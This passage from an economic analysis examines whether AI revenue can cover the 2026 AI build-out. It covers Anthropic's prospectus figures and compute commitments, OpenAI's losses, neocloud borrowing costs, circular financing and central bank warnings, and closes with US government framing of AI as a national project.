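| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion | $66.3 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |

The third-quarter figures are unaudited and come from an amended prospectus of 2 November, detailed in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). First-quarter revenue comes from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and the other first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The 2025 operating loss comes from a draft prospectus leaked in September and reported in *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026).

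Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At 47 percent a quarter, it would still grow almost fivefold in a year. Anthropic told investors not to expect that pace to last, and added that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

Most of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that for every $1 customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $9. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so these customers probably account for about three-quarters of current revenue. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each spent more than $10 million.

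Anthropic's net losses are mostly an accounting charge that grows when investors value the company more highly. Anthropic raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 on a note that converts into $100 worth of shares, and the company's value then doubles. The investor now has a claim on $200 worth of shares, so the company records a $100 expense, although it has paid nobody.

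Charges of this kind made up $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion third-quarter loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion first-half loss, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). The proportion was similar in 2025.

The operating result, which leaves these charges out, is a better guide to whether customers cover Anthropic's costs. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. It also took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic reports an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion,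 but that also leaves out share-based pay, which is a cost to the company's owners.

A company usually rents expensive machines at short notice because it has more work than its own machines can handle. The operating loss is therefore partly evidence of strong demand, although Anthropic also needs compute for its research. Running models for customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 percent of revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Most of the computing went into developing future models.

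Compute is taking a growing share of Anthropic's revenue. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investment note that collects press coverage of the filing, reports that Anthropic had 52 percent of its revenue left after compute costs in the second quarter and 42 percent in the third. Anthropic therefore earned about $2.10 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter and about $1.70 in the third.

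### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's September draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of compute commitments over ten years, 80 percent of which the company could not cancel, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting. The total in the amended prospectus is $895.4 billion, which includes deals signed after the draft and runs to 2045.

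The payments are heaviest in the next few years.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion a year. That is slightly less than its compute bill for the next twelve months, which doesn't include salaries or other expenses.

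About $213.8 billion of the promised spending is in deals that can be cancelled or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding the money to build. For example, Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel with ninety days' notice. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, compares that deal with a twenty-year lease on a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky. Some of the long contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it leaves the machines idle.

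Anthropic can cancel about a quarter of its $895.4 billion in commitments. Zitron's figure of $435 billion that it cannot cancel implies that it can cancel about half, but his figure may leave out leases. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that set no fixed sum.

Suppliers are financing part of the bill. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic is covering chip rent with $42 billion of notes involving Broadcom, a chip designer, at 9 percent interest. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, and a debt growing at 9 percent a year doubles in about eight years. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, so that money is least certain when growth slows.

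Anthropic's customers have promised to spend far less than Anthropic has. As of June 2026, they had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

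Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. Some investors have guessed that they were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both tools let users choose among several companies' models, so a better or cheaper rival could quickly take much of that business. Anthropic's revenue has since grown so much that losing the amount both customers spent in 2025 would now reduce it by less than 2 percent, although their spending has probably grown too.

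### How long Anthropic could pay without growing

These figures allow a rough test of Zitron's claim that the labs cannot pay what they have promised. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $288 billion over those 17 quarters. It also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. It then sold 956 million shares itself at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). That sale brings in about $79 billion before fees. The three sums total about $514 billion.

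That sum would have to cover $447.5 billion of commitments due by the end of 2030. It would also have to cover staff and other non-compute costs, which seem to take roughly $5 billion a quarter in cash, or $85 billion over the period. Even if its revenue did not grow for more than four years, Anthropic would be only about $18 billion short.

If revenue instead halved at once and stayed there, Anthropic's money would last until about the middle of 2029. The company could therefore survive a slump of about two years, if its lenders still honoured the credit line. Afterwards it would have no savings, ageing models and another $448 billion to pay.

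To meet its commitments from revenue alone, Anthropic would need an average of about $125 billion a year until 2030, a little less than twice what it earns now. Zitron estimates that revenue must grow about tenfold in three years, but his figure covers both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI probably accounts for much of the difference.

### OpenAI's weaker position

OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about minus 122 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which cites The Information, a technology news site. That implies an operating loss of about $7 billion in three months, more than five times Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of the year. These figures were leaked, and the two companies may count some items differently.

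OpenAI's costs are falling slowly relative to its revenue. It spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, when it took in $13 billion, and about $2.20 in early 2026. Even at the lower ratio, it would still lose money if its revenue doubled and its costs stayed the same.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to establish. In September, Zitron put the two labs' combined commitments at $1.3 trillion. If he counted Anthropic at the $518 billion in the draft prospectus, that leaves about $780 billion for OpenAI. In July, Todd put the two labs' combined revenue at $100 billion a year. Based on its second quarter, Anthropic was earning at least $46 billion of that, so OpenAI was earning at most about $54 billion.

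On those numbers, OpenAI had promised to spend at least 14 years' worth of its revenue, and Anthropic has promised about 13 years' worth. Anthropic roughly breaks even on operations, so it mostly needs its present customers to stay in order to keep its promises. OpenAI was losing more than it earned, at least early in the year, so it depends on new money from investors.

### What the hyperscalers have to earn back

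Much of what the labs owe goes to the hyperscalers. Anthropic alone has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Its commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its first prospectus and the amendment.

Even without AI revenue, the hyperscalers can pay for between half and nearly all of their 2026 capital spending from their older businesses. But the data centres could still be bad investments, because shareholders will want the money back with a return.

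The yearly amount companies need works like the payment on a home loan, in which equal payments cover both the debt and the interest. For a cost C, a yearly return r and a life of n years, the yearly payment is C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). Recovering $740 billion over five years with a 10 percent return takes $74 billion ÷ 0.379, or about $195 billion a year. That $740 billion is slightly below the $794 billion that analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend in 2026. The companies must have the $195 billion left after paying for electricity, staff and repairs.

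| Assumption about the $740 billion | Needed each year |
|---|---|
| Five years, 10% return | $195 billion |
| Three years, 10% return | $298 billion |
| Six years, 10% return | $170 billion |
| Five years, 7% return | $180 billion |
| Five years, 15% return | $221 billion |
| Equipment over five years, buildings and power over twenty, 10% return | $159 billion |
| The same, leaving out $100 billion unrelated to AI | $138 billion |

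Chip life matters more than the return investors demand. Cutting it from six years to three adds $128 billion a year, while raising the return from 7 to 15 percent adds about $40 billion. The last two rows use Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that equipment is two-thirds of a campus's cost. The $100 billion is about what the largest technology companies spent in 2020, before the boom, on things such as warehouses and ordinary servers.

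AI customers do not yet pay enough to cover even the lowest figure, $138 billion. If the two labs together earned $100 billion a year and both spent 58 percent of it on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, the companies that own the machines would receive $58 billion. Doubling that to allow for the cloud providers' other AI customers gives $116 billion.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the hyperscalers. Much of the equipment bought in 2026 will not start running until 2027 or later, and by then the labs may have far more customers. Revenue of about $240 billion, 2.4 times the July figure, would raise payments for compute to $138 billion. Google and Meta also use many of their chips to improve their own search and advertising, and the resulting income does not show up as AI revenue.

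The $138 billion a year repays only one year of building. If the hyperscalers spend as much on building in 2027, they will need another $138 billion a year, and the same again for each later year. After five years of level spending, they would need about $690 billion a year. As a rule of thumb, every $100 billion of yearly building requires about $108 billion a year from customers by the fifth year. With 58 cents of each dollar of AI revenue going to compute, $100 billion of AI revenue can support about $54 billion of building a year.

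### Falling prices and growing use

Those sums depend on customers continuing to pay roughly today's prices. Compute commitments stay the same in dollars, but by one estimate the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen 99 percent in 18 months. Better software helps by getting more output from the same chips, but rivals can usually make the same improvement and lower their prices.

Anthropic's accounts show a much smaller fall in what customers pay. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion, so the effective price fell by 3 or 4 percent in the quarter. Usage at constant prices rose by about 52 percent.

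The average price falls far more slowly than the price of any one ability because many businesses move to a newer model and give it harder work once an old model's abilities become cheap. A programmer who could once get a short function for a few cents may now pay several dollars for an agent to rewrite a whole module. This gap lasts as long as the newest model is worth paying extra for.

That condition could fail if customers decided that last year's models were good enough and switched to cheap open-source ones. The 99 percent figure would then be a better guide to revenue. Such a change could also lower a lab's value. In PitchBook's analysis, Anthropic's $965 billion valuation before the share sale required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion and gross margins (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the service) of 40 to 50 percent. If margins fell below 35 percent,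 the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less.

Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so its new shareholders expect it to become worth more. Its revenue, now $68 billion a year, would have to grow roughly 50 to 65 percent a year until 2030 to reach PitchBook's range. Anthropic has grown much faster than that, but from a small base. At $450 billion a year, its revenue would be roughly a hundred times what it was in 2025.

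### The revenue each view needs

The same arithmetic roughly shows how fast AI revenue would have to grow for each view to be right. The table starts from the two labs' combined revenue of $100 billion a year in July 2026 and ignores inflation. The last column shows the amount of construction that customers could support without money from investors or the hyperscalers' older businesses.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Revenue in 2031 | Building that customers could support in 2031 |
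|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $54 billion |
| 10% | $161 billion | $87 billion |
| 25% | $305 billion | $165 billion |
| 40% | $538 billion | $290 billion |
| 60% | $1,049 billion | $566 billion |

The argument that paying customers make AI different from post-Apollo space funding depends on AI revenue growing about 40 percent a year. At that rate, customer revenue alone would sustain American AI investment in 2031 at about half of Goldman Sachs's $581 billion figure for 2026. At a little over 60 percent a year, it could support the full amount. Revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, so growth could slow drastically and the argument would still hold.

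The railway comparison fits if AI revenue grows around 25 to 40 percent a year. Demand would keep growing, as British rail passenger and freight traffic did after 1847, but investment could still fall by more than half if outside funding ran out. At about 27 percent annual growth, revenue from customers could pay for building at the 2026 level again by 2036, just within the ten-year cutoff between a slow recovery and a collapse.

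An Apollo-style collapse would require much slower growth and investors no longer willing to fill the gap. If revenue grew 10 percent a year, customers could support only about $140 billion of building in 2036, a quarter of the 2026 level. Revenue would still have grown every year, so this kind of collapse could happen even if people kept using AI.

These thresholds are probably a little too low, because cloud companies pay for electricity and staff out of what the labs pay them. If those costs took a third of the money, revenue would have to grow by about 32 percent a year, not 27, for customers to restore the 2026 level within ten years. But the estimate also leaves out Google's sales of its Gemini models and the advertising income that AI helps bring in, and counting them would lower the required growth.

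Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in a single quarter, so growth of 27 or even 60 percent looks modest. But customer revenue would arrive over ten years, while Anthropic's heaviest payments fall between late 2027 and 2030. Until revenue catches up, investors, lenders and the hyperscalers' older businesses have to cover the difference.

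## How a loss of confidence among investors and lenders would spread

Congress set NASA's budget once a year and never cut the White House's request by more than 11 percent. AI funding depends on thousands of lenders, fund managers and executives who decide separately whether to provide money. Each watches what the others do, so they can withdraw much faster than Congress did. According to Parekh, companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June 2026 and $23 billion in September, a fall of 80 percent in three months. NASA's appropriation took ten years to fall 59 percent in real terms.

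The fall in AI debt funding is less serious than the fall in NASA's appropriation, which was nearly all the money the agency had. Debt is only one source of AI funding, and borrowing can recover after a weak month. The damage depends on what borrowers have to do before it recovers.

### From doubt to cancelled orders

Lenders start to withdraw when they doubt that a project will earn enough to repay them, even if they still think AI is useful. Parekh describes the doubts of October 2026 as doubts about timing, because revenue would take longer to arrive than borrowers had assumed. In *Banks are pulling back*, Mills (2026) found that financiers were starting to admit openly that the spending did not look like it could pay off.

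Lenders who have doubts about a borrower ask for more interest. In June CoreWeave sold a bond that pays 9.625 percent a year until July 2032. Those payments are fixed, so investors who want a higher return will only buy the bond at a lower price. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that investors wanted more than 15 percent by 14 October, and *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that they wanted more than 16 percent by 6 November. At that return, a buyer would pay only about 77 cents for each dollar that CoreWeave has promised to repay. The lower price doesn't change what CoreWeave pays on this bond, but the higher return shows roughly what interest rate the company would have to pay on a new one.

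Interest rates were also rising generally. On 14 October, unexpectedly high US inflation figures briefly pushed the yield on ten-year government bonds above 5.30 percent. The average yield on bonds from companies with weak credit ratings reached 8.41 percent, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's yield was nearly twice that, so the general rise can explain only part of the increase in the company's yield.

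Higher interest rates do the most harm to a company that has to refinance a loan. A builder may take out a short-term loan during construction and plan to replace it with a longer one when customers start paying rent. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked "speculative borrowing that will need to be refinanced at punishingly high rates".

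A builder that cannot borrow stops placing orders, and the delay may allow its customers to leave. Nscale has a $45 billion deal with Anthropic, but Parekh reports that Anthropic can walk away if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Lenders want Anthropic's rent to be certain before they finance the site, but Anthropic could leave if late financing delays the project. In August Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running, out of nearly 500,000 planned. Microsoft has already pulled out as the main tenant of Nscale's first British data centre, where the grid may not supply power until the 2030s, though Nscale says their relationship is unchanged. Anthropic and Microsoft together account for about 85 percent of Nscale's contracts.

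Some of Anthropic's other commitments also depend on the supplier raising the money to build. If lending stopped, those commitments could lapse even if Anthropic remained confident in AI.

Builders still need to raise very large sums. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has yet to complete a data centre and needs $174 billion to deliver on $430 billion of contracts, mostly with OpenAI. The neocloud Nebius has raised perhaps a fifth of the $250 billion that its plans require. Together they still need about $374 billion, equal to all the AI debt issued worldwide in 16 months at September's pace, or in a little over three months at June's. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports a growing concern that there may not be enough capital for everyone's plans.

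Lenders to several builders may also be relying on the same tenant without realising it. Schmedders (2026) points out in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that different deals share the same customer. A fund that lends to SB Energy, Oracle and CoreWeave has three borrowers, but OpenAI is a large customer of all three.

Each cancelled 200-megawatt campus would then cost equipment makers about $5.5 billion in sales, based on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. Their shares would probably fall, along with those of the neoclouds.

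A lower share price makes it harder to raise money from shareholders just when lenders are pulling back. A company that investors value at $50 billion can raise $5 billion by selling new shares equal to 9 percent of the enlarged company. If its valuation halves, it must sell 17 percent to raise the same amount. Lenders also respond to the lower valuation, because shareholders' money absorbs losses before theirs does. They charge still more interest, and the next builder finds it harder to borrow.

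### A billion-dollar loan at 7 and 15 percent

Suppose a neocloud takes out a short-term loan of $1 billion to build a data centre. It plans to replace this with a five-year loan repaid in equal yearly instalments. Its customers' rent leaves $270 million a year after electricity, staff and repairs. Whether this covers the instalments depends on the new loan's interest rate.

| Interest rate on the new loan | Yearly payment | What remains of $270 million |
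|---|---|---|
| 7% | $244 million | $26 million |
| 9.625%, CoreWeave's rate in June 2026 | $261 million | $9 million |
| About 10.9% | $270 million | nothing |
| 15% | $298 million | $28 million short |
| 16% | $305 million | $35 million short |

The neocloud can make its payments at any interest rate up to about 10.9 percent. At 15 percent, it defaults on the first payment if it has no savings, on the second if it has $50 million, and on the fourth if it has $100 million. It would need about $142 million in savings to make all five payments.

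In practice, the lender would do the same calculation and refuse to lend the full amount, because at 15 percent, $270 million a year can repay a loan of only about $905 million. The neocloud would have to find the other $95 million before the construction loan fell due. If its owners would not provide it, the company would default on that day, even with a full data centre and every customer paying on time.

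Falling rent could do the same damage. At 7 percent interest, the neocloud defaults if its income falls by about 10 percent, and at 9.625 percent a fall of about 3 percent is enough. Because customers often rent for short terms, its income is quite likely to fall by a small amount at some point in five years.

Higher interest rates do not raise the cost of loans whose rates are already fixed. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that 96 percent of CoreWeave's debt costs about 7 percent, because customers with top credit ratings have signed the contracts behind it. The 96 percent figure is doubtful, since the June bond alone pays much more than 7 percent. But CoreWeave's second-quarter interest bill was $640 million on $35.6 billion of debt, or about 7 percent a year.

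CoreWeave's difficulty is paying for its expansion. According to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *CoreWeave，撕开了AI算力债务狂欢的第一道裂缝* (2026), the company planned capital expenditure of $35 billion to $39 billion in 2026 and expected revenue of $13.2 billion at most. Even if it spent all its revenue on building, it would need more than $20 billion in outside funding. Borrowing $20 billion at 16 percent instead of 9.625 percent would add about $1.3 billion a year in interest, slightly more than CoreWeave's net interest bill for 2025. CoreWeave would probably cut its building plans long before it failed to pay its existing lenders.

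Bond investors were less sure, and in mid-October prices implied a more than 60 percent chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations, according to a *New York Times* report that Parekh cites. Such figures usually overstate the true risk, because investors also want to be paid for bearing it. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of company and behave irrationally.

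### When suppliers are also investors

Circular financing between suppliers and their customers would make this process worse. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the Bank for International Settlements, provides the best measurement of it. The study covers 1,246 AI companies worldwide, from chipmakers to app developers, and their investment deals between 2021 and 2025.

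By deal value, 55.2 percent of investment in AI companies came from other AI companies. In 46.4 percent of those deals, again by value, the investor and the recipient also traded with each other. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about a quarter of all investment in AI companies came through such circular deals.

The true share is probably smaller, because the study counts each deal at its full value. If Nvidia puts $1 billion into a $10 billion funding round and pension funds supply the rest, the study counts all $10 billion as investment by an AI company. It also calls a relationship circular if the two companies traded at any time in the five years, even if the trade had nothing to do with the deal. However, its data cover shares and debt, so they would miss guarantees, which have become an important form of supplier support.

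Frost and colleagues give sensible reasons for these deals. A chipmaker can see how heavily a customer uses its chips and how quickly the customer is growing, so it may judge the customer's prospects better than a bank could. Customers also want to secure scarce supplies.

The deals can still make demand look stronger than it is. If a chipmaker stopped investing in a lab, it would lose the chip sales that its money had paid for, even if demand from customers outside the deals had not changed.

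SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia are closely tied together. In October 2026, SoftBank sent OpenAI $10 billion that it had raised by selling bonds the month before, according to Jason Lee (2026) in the Korean magazine Prism Agenda. OpenAI uses such money to pay for chips and data centres. Nvidia sells the chips and owns shares in OpenAI, and SoftBank's SB Energy is building one of the data centres, in Ohio. In August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations for that site, where Nvidia will be the only chip supplier.

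Nvidia's holdings in other companies grew from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July, partly through new investment and probably also through rising share prices. If OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia would lose chip sales, write down its OpenAI shares and perhaps have to pay on the guarantee. If its July holdings lost half their value, Nvidia would lose $47 billion.

Nvidia is among the lenders and investors that a struggling neocloud would turn to first, but the event that weakened the neocloud would weaken Nvidia too. In November, Huang's stand-in at Nvidia planned to stop financing customers, before the board brought Huang back. If Nvidia did stop, its customers would have to replace that money with loans from lenders who wanted 15 percent interest.

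### Money that still arrived

Investors did not withdraw from AI altogether in the autumn of 2026. The largest technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. The trading firm Citadel Securities warned clients that even these companies could get into trouble because they support so many weaker borrowers, but it did not forecast a credit crunch.

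The largest companies had been borrowing heavily all year, and lenders were becoming less willing to lend. Wallstreetcn reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX had sold about $244 billion of bonds by July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Hyperscalers' debt relative to their earnings doubled over three quarters. A Goldman Sachs bond trader said a $25 billion sale could now strain a market that had once absorbed more than $75 billion.

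The strongest evidence against a general withdrawal of funding is Anthropic's share sale in November, which raised about $79 billion before fees. That was more than three times the AI debt issued worldwide in September, and enough to pay for all the compute Anthropic has committed to buy in the year to September 2027.

Much of that money will go to the companies that were struggling to borrow. Gibson (2026) reports in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* that Anthropic committed about $35 billion to the neocloud Lambda in 2026, in addition to the $45 billion to Nscale. Anthropic's shareholders are therefore helping to pay for data centres that bond investors may be unwilling to finance directly.

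Companies that build data centres found shareholders harder to persuade. SB Energy had hoped to list at a valuation of $50 billion but put the plan on hold, and Firmus, an Australian data centre company that Nvidia backs, also delayed its listing. Anthropic roughly breaks even on operations, while SB Energy has no finished data centres. Investors seem to have become more selective, which is less dangerous for the labs than for the companies that build for them.

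Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one November week and then recovered part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell by more than a quarter in five days in October. They jumped 18 percent after its November results, but its bonds still signalled risk, according to Scott's *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Surges 18%* (2026). Shareholders and bondholders could both be right. If CoreWeave has an even chance of great success or failure, its shares may be worth buying, but its bondholders can't earn more than the agreed interest, so they have to worry mainly about failure.

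Confidence had also returned quickly after an earlier scare. In June 2026 the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7 percent for a data centre that CoreWeave was to use, down from 10 percent the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). That debt was backed by a particular building and tenant, so its rate is not directly comparable with the 16 percent on CoreWeave's own bond. But the scare and the recovery show that lenders can change their minds about AI in either direction within months.

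In early December Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital spending for 2027 to 2030 from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, attributes the cut to difficulty raising money, limits on infrastructure and growing concern about data centre expansion. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for Microsoft by 11 percent and for Amazon by only 2 percent.

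The cut in neocloud spending is about $129 billion a year, of which perhaps $86 billion would have gone on equipment. This is a serious loss for suppliers, but the new forecast still shows spending growing by about 40 percent in 2027 and a little under 10 percent in 2028. Neoclouds alone probably could not cause a collapse, because their forecast spending of about $189 billion a year is roughly a fifth of the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI in 2026. Total spending could halve only if the hyperscalers also cut deeply.

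### What the central banks fear

Central banks became more worried during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) judged that the risks to financial stability looked moderate, but that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. By June, the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, where all three work, listed AI spending and circular deals among the dangers to the financial system. The report also criticised poor disclosure of pledged assets, according to *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026). A lender may not know which chips or contracts a borrower has already promised to someone else.

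The European Central Bank compared the AI boom with the dotcom and subprime bubbles in November. Its main concern was debt that does not yet appear on companies' balance sheets, like Meta's obligations for the Hyperion campus. Under American accounting rules, a company does not record a data centre lease until it starts using the building (Lichtenberg 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

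If AI earnings disappointed, the hyperscalers would still have to add these debts to their books as each data centre opened, so their credit ratings could worsen even if they had stopped signing new deals. Lichtenberg compares this to December 2007, when the American bank Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles back onto its own books. Citigroup did so at once, whereas the hyperscalers would add their leases over several years, which would give them more time to raise money but also prolong the strain.

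Central banks' estimates of the hidden commitments are similar in size but cover different companies and obligations. The ECB found more than $4 trillion at eight companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic. The Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion at seven. The Bank of England's figure of just over $4 trillion covers six hyperscalers and includes their ordinary debts (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). None of these is an estimate of losses. The ECB's total, like Zitron's, probably counts some linked commitments twice.

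How far losses would spread depends partly on who bears them. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that European banks have no large direct exposure to a fall in AI assets. They could still lose money through their links with investment funds, insurers and other non-bank lenders. Banks have much more capital to absorb losses than they had in 2007, so a repeat of the financial crisis seems unlikely. But a fund whose investors want their money back may have to sell whatever it can.

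The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that trouble in one market is now more likely to reach others. In a severe shock, investors who lost money on AI shares might sell government bonds to repay their loans, which would raise governments' borrowing costs. This has not happened so far. Some hedge funds made price swings larger by cutting their borrowing in the autumn, but the effects on other markets were limited.

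The Bank of England also suggests that AI companies are helping to push up the interest rates they face. It expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Such large borrowers compete with everyone else for savings, and the Bank expects their borrowing needs to grow in 2027. The boom could therefore slow because borrowing became too expensive, even if nobody lost confidence in AI.

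### Who could keep paying

If new outside money stopped altogether, some payers could continue for years and others only for months.

| Payer | Main source of money | How long it could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Advertising, software and ordinary cloud services | Indefinitely, at between half and nearly all of their 2026 spending |
| Anthropic | Customers, savings and the share sale | Until about the middle of 2029, even if revenue halved, as long as lenders honoured its credit line |
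| OpenAI | Customers and new investment | Probably less than a year without deep cuts, unless it has large savings |
| Neoclouds | Rent from customers, and loans for new sites | Existing sites until contracts end or loans fall due; new building would stop almost at once |

The hyperscalers could borrow more if lenders were still willing. In July, Goldman Sachs estimated that raising their debt to the level of large American banks would provide only about $510 billion, Wallstreetcn reports. If their older businesses paid for half of an $800 billion yearly programme, that sum would cover the rest for about 15 months. They would then have to rely on those businesses' earnings.

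Managers could cut spending much sooner than that to please shareholders, though their contracts would limit how fast. A hyperscaler that has signed a lease must pay once the data centre opens, so it would first cut sites it has not yet leased. Because of the large commitments that alarm central banks, builders would therefore still receive some money after investors and lenders had lost confidence.

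The estimate for OpenAI is the least certain because it rests on leaked figures. If the company were still losing about $7 billion a quarter on operations, SoftBank's $10 billion would last a little over four months. OpenAI could make its money last longer by training fewer new models, but its compute commitments would leave it less room to cut spending than its size suggests.

A neocloud's data centre can keep operating after the company defaults. Suppose the lenders in the example above take over the billion-dollar site and sell it for $600 million. Even at 15 percent interest over five years, the buyer would need about $179 million a year to cover that price, while the site earns $270 million. The buyer could cut rents enough to reduce the site's earnings by a third and still pay its lenders.

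Customers would benefit from the low rents, but nobody could build a new site for $1 billion and compete with them. New construction would stay low until demand caught up or the cheap chips wore out. Because chips last only five or six years, this effect alone would probably not keep investment down for the full decade that a collapse requires, but it could keep spending low for several years after lenders regained confidence.

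## Would governments step in or lose interest?

If investors and lenders pulled back, AI companies would probably ask the government for help, as banks, airlines and carmakers have done. Washington could lend to them, guarantee their debts or buy their shares, or it could let them go bankrupt. American politicians describe AI as a national contest, much as Kennedy's administration described the race to the Moon, but they have committed very little public money to it.

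### The language of a national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also wanted a national programme, but thought Apollo was a better model. They argued that secrecy would make the public distrust AI. Nuclear power had caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but its association with the bomb had helped turn people against it. They also argued that a race to build the most infrastructure would favour China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

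Chessen and Martell admire Apollo's openness and its scholarships but do not discuss what happened to its budget. Their plan would spread AI through schools, clinics and small businesses, and pay for safety research and power plants. The promise to land on the Moon by a set date protected Apollo's funding. Their plan includes no comparable promise, so Congress could trim it in any year without visibly breaking its word.

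They put the cost of both Apollo and the Manhattan Project at about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or $100 billion today. (NASA's share of about 0.75 percent in 1966 covers the whole agency in its most expensive year.)

President Donald Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform for research. The mission is meant more to use AI in science than to build frontier models, and an executive order cannot appropriate money.

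In October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will coordinate federal work to keep America ahead, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. An earlier order told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The AP article mentions no budget for the task force, whereas Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon raised NASA's appropriation fivefold in three years.

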